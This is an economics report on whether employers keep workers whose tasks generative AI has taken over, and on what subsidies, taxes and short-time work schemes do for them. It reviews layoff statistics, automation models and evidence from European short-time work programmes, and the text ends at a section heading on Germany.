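# Keeping workers displaced by AI in their firms: what induces employers to do it, and whether it helps

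## What does it mean to keep a worker whose job AI has taken over?

Job retention means keeping employees on the payroll when their employer has less work for them than before. Governments have supported it for decades, mostly in recessions, by paying part of these employees' wages, on the reasoning that demand will return and the firm will need the same people again. Generative artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that produces text, code and images on request, raises a harder problem. When it takes over the work of a claims clerk or a junior programmer, that work will probably not return to a person. The employer must decide what to do with an employee whose old job is gone, and governments must decide whether to influence that choice.

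In this report, a worker is displaced when a technology takes over their tasks, whether or not the employer then dismisses them. Many labour economists use the word only for people who have already lost their jobs, but the wider meaning is more useful here because it also covers workers whose employers keep them.

### What a firm can do

Take an insurer with 100 clerks who read claims forms and type the details into a database. It buys an AI system that does most of this work, displacing the clerks. The insurer can respond in several ways, and most firms would combine them.

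| Response | What the insurer does | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Lays off 60 clerks with severance pay | The 60 clerks |
| Attrition | Leaves a post empty whenever a clerk quits or retires | Applicants who would have filled those posts |
| Hiring freeze | Stops recruiting altogether, trainees included | People looking for a first job |
| Shorter hours | Puts all 100 clerks on a three-day week | Every clerk, in part, unless someone makes up the pay |
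| Redeployment | Trains 60 clerks to investigate fraud | Outside candidates for the fraud jobs |

Retention means keeping a displaced worker on the payroll, whether in the same job, on shorter hours or in a new job. For example, a clerk who stays on to check the AI system's entries has been retained. Redeployment is a type of retention in which the firm moves the worker to a different job, usually with training. The same clerk might be redeployed as a fraud investigator.

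Attrition and hiring freezes both work through what economists call the hiring margin, meaning that the firm recruits fewer people instead of dismissing current employees. How quickly this shrinks the staff depends on turnover. If one clerk in ten leaves each year and the insurer replaces none of them, 100 clerks become 59 after five years without any dismissals. But if the software can do the work of 60 clerks from next month, attrition is too slow, and the insurer must either keep the surplus staff or lay them off.

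Firms sometimes choose to keep more workers than current output needs because they expect to need them later, a practice called labour hoarding. For example, a parts maker may keep its welders through a six-month slump because finding and training new ones would cost more. This only pays if the slump ends, so economists distinguish a temporary shock, in which the value of a job falls and then recovers, from a persistent shock, in which it does not recover. Cabin crew faced a temporary shock when lockdowns grounded flights in 2020, while newspaper typesetters faced a persistent one once journalists could lay out pages on a computer. AI displacement looks more like the typesetters' case, although some employers may find that they overrated the software and want the workers back.

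A job retention scheme is any public scheme that pays firms or their workers so that workers keep their jobs, such as Britain's pandemic furlough programme. Short-time work, the best-known type, replaces part of the pay employees lose for hours not worked, while they keep their jobs. Under Germany's version, Kurzarbeit, a machinist on half hours takes home well over half the usual pay. Employment protection covers the laws, court rulings and agreements that make dismissal slow, costly or forbidden, such as a rule that an employer must offer a suitable vacancy before dismissing anyone.

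The objections to keeping people in their jobs involve three concepts. Deadweight is subsidy paid for jobs that would have survived without it, such as a grant to the insurer if it already meant to keep all its clerks. A zombie job would not cover its costs without support and survives only because of it, like that of a clerk who retypes forms the software has already read. Reallocation is the movement of workers from shrinking or less productive firms to growing or more productive ones. It slows if that clerk stays while a nearby hospital cannot fill jobs at its admissions desk.

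### How many layoffs employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted US figures on job cuts attributed to AI come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the cuts employers announce each month. It has tracked AI as a stated reason since 2023. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 such cuts for 2025. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, bringing the total since 2023 to 214,218, according to *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) in the trade magazine Human Resources Director.

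AI now accounts for roughly a fifth of all announced job cuts, but the total has fallen. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put this year's cuts for all reasons at 692,510 through November, down 41% from the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025.

The monthly number of job cuts blamed on AI varies widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May recorded 38,579, the highest ever and 40% of all cuts that month. The count was 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Much of the rebound may be due to Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio. Human Resources Director reported that the company announced in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. Ohio's announced cuts rose to 15,790, from 1,380 a year earlier.

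A target for 2030 may not lead to dismissals, however. If between 5.5% and 8.5% of those employees left each year and the company replaced none of them, it would reach its goal in four years without layoffs. Some announced cuts never happen, and CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the Challenger series partly because it does not separate cuts that are due soon from more distant ones.

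Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, separately counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's figure through October works out at about 193,000, which is fairly close. The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because both counts depend on employers announcing layoffs and naming AI as the reason. As Lichtenberg points out, such counts miss teams that shrink through attrition and vacancies that never appear.

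### Why a layoff is hard to pin on AI

Challenger records the reason an employer gives for job cuts but does not verify it. Employers can therefore engage in "AI-washing", which means blaming AI for cuts that have another cause. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. Conversely, a firm that fears bad publicity or a dispute with its union may describe cuts caused by AI as "restructuring".

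Even a candid employer would often struggle to answer. Briggs has found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Suppose the insurer keeps its surplus clerks for two years, then lets 30 of them go when a recession arrives. It would still have had work for them without the software, and it might have waited for them to leave if there had been no recession. A tally that assigns each cut to one reason has to leave out one of these causes.

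AI also rarely takes over a whole job. If it takes over half of each clerk's tasks, the insurer may combine the remaining tasks into 50 jobs and choose whom to dismiss by salary or length of service. The people it dismisses may not be the ones whose work AI does best.

Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, argued in April that companies were moving the budget for some roles to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. A company that cuts its marketing department to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but no technology has taken over the marketers' tasks. These workers are not displaced in the sense defined above, and retraining them to work with the software would not address the reason they lost their jobs.

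Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data company Lightcast have suggested that an employer's plan should name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). An outsider can check whether claims entry has moved to a particular system, but nobody can check "efficiencies from AI". Any subsidy, tax or disclosure rule that applies only to AI-related dismissals needs a test like this, and employers will have a financial interest in how they answer it.

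### The people firms never hired

Layoff announcements leave out so much that researchers have looked at employment figures instead. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a US research group that studies jobs and skills, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report extends the 2005–2019 growth path of US white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual figure is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. The researchers' explanation is that employers never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

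They add that AI may not be the whole cause, since higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have contributed. The size of the shortfall also depends on which trend line is used. A gap between a trend and a total cannot show by itself whether people left their jobs or never got one, which would take records of who joined and who left.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could do the tasks involved. Across all ages, they found no widespread job loss. Employment grew by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

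Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The researchers also found that hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 for every age group. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would produce. Hiring of young workers, however, fell more in the most exposed jobs.

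It is uncertain how much of this AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The decline for young workers in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, is about 18 percentage points. It falls to about 9 points after they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, after they also adjust for interest rates and remote work. Education may be the real explanation, or AI may affect graduate occupations more because it is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach.

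Another reason for care is that similar relative declines occurred around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI, according to work by Meng and Chen cited in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026). However, the gap has kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention some contrary evidence on layoffs, a study that found signs of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California.

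### What this means for policy

A policy aimed only at layoffs would therefore miss part of the adjustment, possibly the larger part. Suppose, for illustration, that AI explains a third of the white-collar shortfall, or 500,000 jobs. Suppose also that employers carried out all 214,218 cuts they have blamed on AI, and that all of these are among the 500,000. More than half the loss would still be jobs that nobody was hired to fill, and the people who would have filled them have no employer that could retain them.

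A second difficulty is that departure rates are falling. If firms are already keeping most of their experienced staff in exposed jobs, a subsidy for doing so may mostly pay for what they would have done anyway. That could change quickly if Briggs is right that firms wait for a recession before cutting staff.

Governments and firms have four main ways to encourage keeping workers. A subsidy, such as short-time work, pays part of the cost of keeping someone. Dismissal law makes it more expensive to let someone go, or forbids it in some cases. A tax can charge firms for replacing people with AI, and a tax credit can reward them for retaining and retraining those people. A pledge is a firm's own promise not to cut jobs, which may bind it by contract or only by reputation. All four act most directly on people who already have a job. An insurer, for example, could keep a promise not to dismiss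 any of its 100 clerks and still not take on another trainee for ten years. Some of these measures could also discourage hiring, a risk that economists have studied most closely in Europe.

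## Why might firms cut too many jobs, and when is keeping a worker wasteful?

An employer deciding whether to keep a displaced worker compares what each choice costs the firm. Economists who want governments to intervene argue that employers ignore losses to other people or often misjudge the firm's own costs. The main argument against intervention is that the worker could produce more elsewhere.

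### When the work will come back

Suppose a firm pays an employee 4,000 a month and the value of what she produces falls to 3,000. The firm now loses 1,000 each month it keeps her. Dismissing her costs 6,000 in severance, and finding and training a replacement later would cost 5,000.

If the fall lasts ten months, it costs 10,000 to keep her and 11,000 to dismiss her and rehire. A firm that can afford to wait will keep her without a subsidy. If the fall lasts longer than eleven months, dismissal is cheaper.

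The firm rarely knows in advance how long the fall in work will last. Suppose the work returns after ten months with probability p, and otherwise never returns. Keeping the worker for those ten months costs 10,000, plus 6,000 in severance if the work doesn't return. Dismissing her now costs 6,000, plus 5,000 to replace her if it does. Keeping her is cheaper only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

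If the firm could find out in three months, the threshold would drop to 3/11, or 27%. An employer can often test AI software before dismissing anyone. An insurer that runs a claims system alongside its clerks for three months learns, at a modest cost, whether it still needs them.

### Costs the employer does not bear

A firm may be unable to afford to keep an employee even when that would cost less in the end than dismissing and replacing her. From the seventh month, keeping her has cost more than her severance would have, so a firm that can raise 6,000 but not 10,000 may dismiss her and pay for a replacement once sales recover. A bank could lend it the difference, but banks struggle to tell which firms' customers will return. This was a strong argument for support in 2020, when lockdowns cut off the revenue of sound businesses. It is weaker for jobs displaced by AI, because a firm that has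 just replaced staff with cheaper software has lower costs and no obvious loss of sales.

Dismissal also costs the government money. Suppose the fall lasts twelve months, so that dismissing the employee saves the firm 1,000. If she is out of work for four months, draws 2,000 a month in benefits and pays 1,000 a month less in tax, the government loses 12,000. The country as a whole loses the 3,000 a month she would have produced, but not the benefits, which are a transfer from taxpayers to her. A subsidy of slightly more than 1,000 would persuade the firm to keep her and leave the government better off, provided it did not also go to firms that would have kept their staff anyway.

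Rigid pay is another reason for inefficient dismissals. If the employee's best alternative were worth 2,500 a month, both she and the firm would gain from her staying on at, say, 2,900. Such deals are rare because contracts fix pay, managers worry about morale, and an employee cannot easily check a firm's claim that her work has lost a quarter of its value. Cutting her hours and pay by a quarter would have a similar effect. However, in many countries workers can claim unemployment benefit if they lose all their hours but not if they lose only a quarter of them, which makes layoffs relatively attractive. Short-time work removes this bias by paying for the missing hours.

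Cutting pay or hours instead of jobs suits a temporary shock. When AI does the work, the cut would have to be permanent, and it would have to grow as the software became cheaper.

### How well employers judge what AI can do

Employers may also overestimate the technology. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organisations in early 2025. Of these, 39% said they had made people redundant as a result of deploying AI. Among that group, 55% admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies, or about a fifth of all the leaders surveyed (Orgvue, *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant*, 2025).

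The research firm Forrester later told its clients that 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation regretted it, according to ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring*. The number probably comes from Orgvue, so it should not count as separate evidence. Forrester also forecast in *Predictions 2026* that firms would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, often by hiring offshore or at lower wages. If so, many of the people who lost their jobs would gain little from the reversal.

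Surveys disagree widely on how often firms rehire after AI-led layoffs. Orgvue surveyed 300 US managers in human resources (HR) in September 2025, and its *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) reports that 32% of organisations that had cut jobs on the promise of AI savings had needed to rehire. In February 2026, Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find jobs, polled 600 HR professionals who had all made layoffs in the previous year. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that about 33% of firms with AI-led layoffs had already refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and another 36% had refilled more than half. Bramwell's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll in which nine in ten HR leaders regretted such layoffs.

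Another widely quoted figure, from the assessment company SHL's survey of 2,036 employed adults in the US and Britain, is harder to interpret because two sources describe it differently. Hong's *'AI rebounding'* (2026) reports that employers are asking back nearly 20% of US workers replaced by AI. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a blog post, gives the same share for all the American respondents. If a fifth of all US workers had been asked back, that would be more than 30 million people, over a hundred times the number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. Either the figure covers only workers whom AI had replaced, or respondents understood the question very loosely.

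These surveys are weak evidence that firms cut too many jobs. A "wrong decision" could mean dismissing the wrong person or handling the dismissal badly. Several of the companies that commission the surveys sell services to firms planning layoffs. The surveys also concentrate on employers who cut staff, so they miss the opposite mistake of keeping people too long. Most of the answers date from 2025 or early 2026, and an AI system that performed poorly then may since have improved enough to do the job.

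The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at firms with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using AI agents or similar technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions, which were almost as common at firms with modest or negative returns on the technology as at firms with higher returns.

This suggests that cutting staff does not distinguish successful adopters from the rest, but it does not show that the cuts were mistakes. The executives judged their own returns, and the comparison covers how many firms cut jobs, not how deeply. Angelo (2026) reported that Gartner's analyst saw the reductions as mostly small and one-off. Gartner (2026) separately estimated that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 were due to AI having made employees more productive, which fits the idea that firms cut jobs first and hope for results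 later.

Even frequent mistakes would not by themselves justify a subsidy. A firm that cuts too deeply pays for rehiring, and Hong reported that workers whom employers ask back now want higher pay and more job security. The firm therefore has a reason to be careful, and a ministry is unlikely to know better than an insurer whether software can process the insurer's claims. But the firm ignores the harm to the employee in the meantime, which supports giving firms a reason to test the software before they dismiss workers. In the worked example, a three-month test was worthwhile if the chance of the work returning exceeded 27%. Orgvue's 32% is near that threshold, but it is a share of firms, not jobs.

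### Layoffs that cost other firms customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would cut too many jobs even if they forecast perfectly, because workers are also customers. Dismissed workers spend less, and most of the lost spending would have gone to firms other than the one that dismissed them.

In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers, and each chooses what share of its tasks to automate with AI. Each automated task displaces one worker and saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to integrate than the last, and k measures how quickly that difficulty grows.

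Each displaced worker costs the firms as a group ℓ in sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products, and η is the share of lost income that a new job or benefits replace. The firms split sales equally, so a firm that dismisses a worker loses only ℓ/N, and it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate only (s − ℓ)/k.

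Suppose the wage is 100 and AI does the same task for 30, so s is 70. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their income, so ℓ is 35. Suppose also that k is 100 and there are seven firms. Each firm then bears only 5 of the 35 in lost sales and automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would automate 35%.

When firms each automate 35% of their tasks, automation adds about 6.1 to a firm's profit per task, counting both automated and non-automated tasks. At 65%, it adds 1.6. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70% and the gain would fall to zero. Workers also lose more income as firms automate more. Yet no firm benefits from automating less on its own, because it would give up savings and still lose sales when its rivals cut jobs.

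The result depends on what happens to the money firms save. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits there, the gap narrows but remains. With seven firms, and owners who spend half their profits on these products, my figure of 65% above would fall only to 61%. A stronger objection is that the model covers a single sector. Money that the owners or the AI suppliers spend elsewhere is income for other firms, but the model leaves out that income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that in a real economy layoffs in one sector also reduce sales in every other. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the savings people spend. A central bank could also cut interest rates if it saw spending fall.

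The model also measures gains and losses in money. Firms in the basic version always sell the same quantity, so prices fall when spending falls. Buyers gain from the lower prices, but the calculation leaves that gain out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar problem when they extend the model to AI that produces more than a person does.

The result also depends on whether displaced workers recover their income. If they move to better-paid jobs, η rises above one and the conclusion reverses, with firms automating too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because displaced workers have suffered large, lasting income losses in the past. They present the model as a warning and do not claim that firms are already in the trap, since displacement so far may be too small for the effect to show. If the effect did appear, profits would fall while firms laid off large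 numbers of people.

Even if the model is right, it does not show that workers should stay with their employers. Their income is what matters, so severance pay, benefits or a new job elsewhere would also raise η. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would close the gap completely.

### Workers who cannot borrow or move quickly

Automation can also be too fast because of the difficulties displaced workers face in changing occupation. In the model in Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024), automation lowers pay throughout an occupation. Workers can switch only occasionally, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are less productive afterwards because some of their skills do not transfer. Their income drops at first and partly recovers later.

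Someone in this position cannot borrow enough against the better years, so an extra 1,000 is worth far more to them now than in ten years. Firms ignore this when they decide how much to invest in automation, because they discount future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who are not short of money. Slower automation gives up some later output but raises displaced workers' income in the years when they need it most. This can improve efficiency even if the government does not care about inequality.

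Beraja and Zorzi fitted a richer version of their model to US data, including the path of wages by occupation since 1980. In the model, half of the transition to automation takes 16 years without intervention. The best policy lengthens this to 22 years with a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%.

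That gain is modest, and it depends on the government not being able to compensate displaced workers fully. If the government could, paying them directly would be better than slowing automation. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments would pay enough. Matching the tax's benefit to displaced workers through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 for the average worker. The total would be orders of magnitude more than the US budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose jobs to imports.

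Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also arrive at a temporary tax, but for a distributional reason, because losing income hurts displaced workers more than the same gain helps everyone else. In their model, when a machine can do a type of job, pay for that job falls to the cost of the machine, because firms will not pay a person more. Workers then leave that type of job at a fixed rate. Using the wages of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, they estimate that rate at 2.7% a year, which would leave about three-quarters of the workers still there after ten years.

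A tax on the machines makes them more expensive, so pay in the jobs they can do rises by the same percentage. A small tax reduces output only slightly because it discourages only those uses of the machines that were barely worthwhile, while every worker still in those jobs gets the full increase. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automating routine jobs would have been 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, and would then have faded out. Without it, displaced workers' income fell by 12% by 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The tax would have eliminated their overall welfare loss of 1% to 3%.

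They found no such benefit from slower technological progress itself. A tax raises revenue that the government can hand back and leaves the better machines available, whereas slower progress makes every machine in use less productive.

Lehr and Restrepo accept that aid to the affected workers alone would be better than a tax if governments could target it, but it is hard to distinguish people displaced by technology from those who lose jobs in ordinary turnover. They also leave out reasons why firms might adopt new technology too slowly, such as competitors learning for free from early adopters. The tax they recommend would be in addition to any subsidy needed to correct for slow adoption.

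Both models fit a gradual decline in an occupation's pay better than one firm's decision to dismiss 60 clerks next month. Neither includes any special benefit from staying with the same employer. They support protecting displaced workers' income for a time and slowing the change. Keeping those workers in their old jobs would partly achieve this, but it could also discourage them from moving to other work. Lehr and Restrepo find that a tax should be phased out faster if it discourages workers from moving.

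### Too many displaced workers at once

The best argument in this literature for spreading dismissals over time is in the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026). Levy Yeyati fixes eventual automation at 35% of all tasks and varies only how fast it happens.

In his model, displaced workers need training places, instructors and counsellors, all of which are limited. When few people are waiting, workers complete the process in about nine and a half months on average. As more join, each person's progress slows, and some give up and leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring. Those who finish enter their new occupations in a larger wave, which temporarily lowers pay there.

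He compares two transitions, in which adoption takes 14.6 years and 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. In his main scenario, the system can help about 2.6% of the workforce a year. The faster transition raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force from 8% to 26%. For the extra speed to be worthwhile, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% once adoption is complete, counting the value of people's time outside work, or by 12% counting only market output. Of the three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain that he uses (1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%), only the highest exceeds 7.2%, and none reaches 12%.

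A worker displaced at the peak also slows everyone else in the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates the cost to others at 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years from the worker's own transition. If the worker is displaced five years later, the cost to others falls to 0.46 years. Employers have no reason to consider these costs when deciding when to dismiss someone.

These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Levy Yeyati tries a range of values for the system's capacity rather than estimating it, and doubling the capacity cuts the cost to others at the peak from 1.29 years to 0.31. If AI eventually automates 25% of tasks instead of 35%, the required productivity gain falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. If capacity could expand in step with the number of people who need it, the cost to others would disappear.

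If the congestion is real, keeping some workers for longer could help even when their jobs are certain to end. An employer that retrains its own staff also reduces the load on the shared system. But the benefit depends on staggering the departures. If every firm kept its surplus staff until a subsidy expired on the same date, the congestion would only be delayed.

### When the work will not come back

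Suppose the employee's output in the worked example has permanently fallen to 3,000 a month. Keeping her then loses the firm 1,000 a month, which after six months adds up to more than the one-time cost of 6,000 for dismissing her. A government could cover this loss, but after a year it would have spent 12,000, and the firm would still dismiss her when the payments stopped.

The subsidy itself only moves money from taxpayers to the firm. The economic loss is the extra output she could have produced elsewhere. If she could find a job in which she produces 3,600 a month after three months of searching, she will have to go through that search either now or a year from now, so delaying it for a year loses 600 a month, or 7,200 in total. The 12,000 spent on the subsidy would have replaced her full pay during the three months of searching.

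However, a job can be worth keeping even when it produces less than it pays. If the most she could produce elsewhere were 2,800, the country would be better off if she stayed, even though her pay is too high for the firm to keep her. This is realistic for an older clerk in a town with few employers. Keeping her at full pay would need a subsidy of 1,000 a month until she retired, and topping up her wage in a lower-paid job elsewhere might be cheaper.

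Redeployment is more promising because it can raise what she produces. Suppose 6,000 of retraining would lift her output to 4,300 in a post that the firm needs to fill. Dismissing her and hiring someone else would cost 11,000 (6,000 in severance and 5,000 in recruitment and training). Retraining her is therefore 5,000 cheaper, and the firm earns 300 a month from her work, so it needs no subsidy.

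That holds only if the firm needs the post filled, because otherwise the extra output has no buyer. The 6,000 must also include her pay while she trains, so at 4,000 a month she can spend at most six weeks away from her work. If the course alone cost 6,000 and she also spent three months on full pay producing nothing, the total would be 18,000, and the firm would do better to hire an outsider.

A subsidy could make a difference in cases that fall between these. If retraining cost 14,000 in total, the firm would save 3,000 by dismissing her, while the government might lose 12,000 in benefit payments and missed tax if she were then out of work for four months. A grant of a little over 3,000 would leave both the firm and the government better off. That gain shrinks if the outsider the firm would otherwise have hired is unemployed, because one of the two would be on benefits either way.

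## Do short-time work subsidies save jobs, and are the workers better off?

Economists have studied short-time work more closely than any other subsidy for keeping staff. Nearly all the evidence comes from recessions, especially that of 2008–2009, when employers cut hours because demand had fallen. None of the studies below followed workers whose tasks had been automated, but they can show whether firms respond to a subsidy and what happens to the workers it covers. A few also show what happens when demand doesn't recover, which is the closest they come to AI displacement.

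### How a scheme runs

In most countries the firm, rather than the worker, applies for the subsidy. *The Micro and Macro Economics of Short-Time Work* (Cahuc, 2024) describes the usual sequence. An employer shows that its sales or production have fallen, consults its employees and asks a public agency for approval. It then cuts hours, pays the employees for the lost hours from its own funds and claims the money back. It doesn't have to fix the hours in advance, so it can adjust them from month to month as business changes.

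Germany's Kurzarbeit pays 60% of the net pay that an employee loses, or 67% if the employee has children. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions. The fall in work must be temporary and have an economic cause or result from an unavoidable event. The firm must already have tried other remedies, such as having staff use up banked overtime. At least a third of its employees must each lose at least 10% of their hours, though the government lowered the one-third requirement to a tenth during the pandemic.

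Once the agency admits the firm, the firm decides each month how far to cut each person's hours. It submits a calculation for each employee, and the agency reimburses it. When the spell ends, the agency checks whether the firm met the conditions throughout. The firm keeps paying social security contributions on most of the lost pay, so idle hours still cost it money. Support normally lasts up to 12 months, but governments extend it in crises, and the limit reached 28 months during the pandemic.

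An insurer whose software has permanently taken over its clerks' work would not qualify for ordinary Kurzarbeit, which covers only temporary losses of work. Germany has a separate scheme for restructuring.

Italy's main recession scheme, the Cassa Integrazione Guadagni Straordinaria (CIGS), was looser. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) describes its rules before a 2015 reform. CIGS replaced about 80% of lost pay, up to a monthly cap of €1,065 in 2009, and the social security agency paid workers directly. Firms had to explain their difficulties and submit a recovery plan, but the labour ministry approved 99.99% of applications. Firms with up to 50 employees paid a fee of 3% of the subsidy, and larger firms paid 4.5%.

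A firm could use CIGS for 12 months in a crisis or 24 months for a restructuring, and almost all used it for 12. Most put every eligible employee on the scheme, and the average cut in hours was a little over 35%. Firms did not have to train anyone and could still dismiss people. The workers did not have to look for another job.

Agencies find it hard to check whether hours have fallen. Cahuc describes a German survey from the pandemic in which about 38% of employees on short-time work reported an unchanged workload, and about 18% said they worked more hours than their employer had declared. The public would have paid subsidies for both groups even though their work had not disappeared.

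### Firms that could use the scheme and firms that could not

Comparing firms that use short-time work with firms that do not can mislead, because firms apply when they are in trouble. One French study of this kind found that establishments with permission to use short-time work were more likely to go bankrupt, a result that reflects which firms apply more than what the subsidy does. Later researchers have looked for cases where the rules, or officials' decisions, gave the subsidy to some firms but not to similar ones.

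Giupponi and Landais found such a case in Italy. A firm could use CIGS only if it had more than 15 full-time-equivalent employees and the right administrative code. The agency had assigned codes under a circular from the 1970s, so two firms in the same narrow industry could have different codes for reasons unrelated to the recession. Among firms with 5 to 25 employees, the researchers measured how the gap between those just above and just below 15 employees changed after 2008, and compared that change between firms with and without eligible codes. They needed the firms without eligible codes because stricter dismissal rules also began at 15 employees, whatever a firm's code.

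In firms that used it, CIGS cut hours per employee by about 40% and raised headcount by about 45%, compared with what would have happened without it. Total hours worked were about 12% lower. Employment fell in firms with and without the scheme, but much less in those that used it.

The main reason was that the rate at which workers left fell by 34%, while hiring changed little. The cut in hours also seems to have been real, because value added per worker fell by about half, which would not have happened if staff had secretly kept working their usual hours.

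These effects are very large, and the method is one reason to be cautious about them. Eligibility raised the share of firms using CIGS by only about five percentage points. Giupponi and Landais attribute the headcount gap of roughly 2% across all eligible firms to the few that used the scheme because they were eligible, which turns it into an effect of about 45%. Any small unrelated difference between eligible and ineligible firms would be magnified in the same way. They looked for such a difference among firms too small to qualify and among firms without the right codes, and found nothing significant.

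The researchers separated the effect of a single year's subsidy from that of earlier use. They found that headcount was about 22% higher while the subsidy ran, but the difference disappeared as soon as the subsidy ended. Their estimates for later years are imprecise but close to zero.

### Approved and refused applicants in Switzerland

Swiss firms apply to their canton for short-time work subsidies, and cantons differed in how they judged applications. Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession*, used these differences to compare establishments whose applications succeeded with similar ones whose applications failed. They estimate that without the scheme, the 7,857 establishments on it in 2009 would have dismissed another 20,600 workers into unemployment by 2012, more than a third of whom would have been unemployed for a long time.

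The Swiss subsidy prevented dismissals instead of postponing them. According to Cahuc's summary, employment in the approved establishments, measured in full-time jobs, was 9% to 17% higher four and a half years after they applied. The scheme preserved 0.19 to 0.36 full-time jobs per participating worker.

That ratio does not mean that two-thirds or more of the money was wasted, because five people who each give up a fifth of their hours can save one full-time job between them, which is a ratio of 0.2. Judging waste requires comparing the jobs saved with the hours subsidised, which is a question of public cost.

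The Swiss comparison is reliable only to the extent that the refused firms resembled the approved ones. Kopp and Siegenthaler matched the firms on recorded characteristics, but officials may have refused some for reasons missing from the data, such as having very few orders. The scheme also reduced hiring, so although it saved the jobs of existing staff, it may have made a first job harder to find.

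### Gains only for the hardest-hit firms in France

The French results are less favourable on average. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux compared firms in areas where officials approved applications at different rates and where revenue had fallen by different amounts. The scheme clearly reduced hours, but they found no significant effect on total employment in 2009 and only small gains by 2011.

The effect depended on how much revenue a firm had lost. Among firms with the largest falls in revenue, short-time work raised both employment and total hours, and the gains lasted at least until 2011. In the other firms, it cut hours without saving jobs.

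Suppose sales fall by 10% at one firm and by half at another. Without a subsidy, the first firm would probably keep all its workers and let them work at an easier pace for a few months. With a subsidy for hours not worked, it sends them home for half a day a week, and the government pays for jobs that were never at risk. The second firm would dismiss some of its workers without the subsidy, so the subsidy can save their jobs. Cahuc also reviews a study of US firms, which fits this pattern. Firms in industries sensitive to the business cycle had layoff rates about 14% lower when they used short-time work, but short-time work made no difference in more stable industries.

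AI displacement does not fit neatly into either category. It can remove most of the value of one person's job while the firm's revenue holds up or grows. Many schemes use falling revenue to identify firms in need, and that test would miss this worker.

### Six more months in Germany

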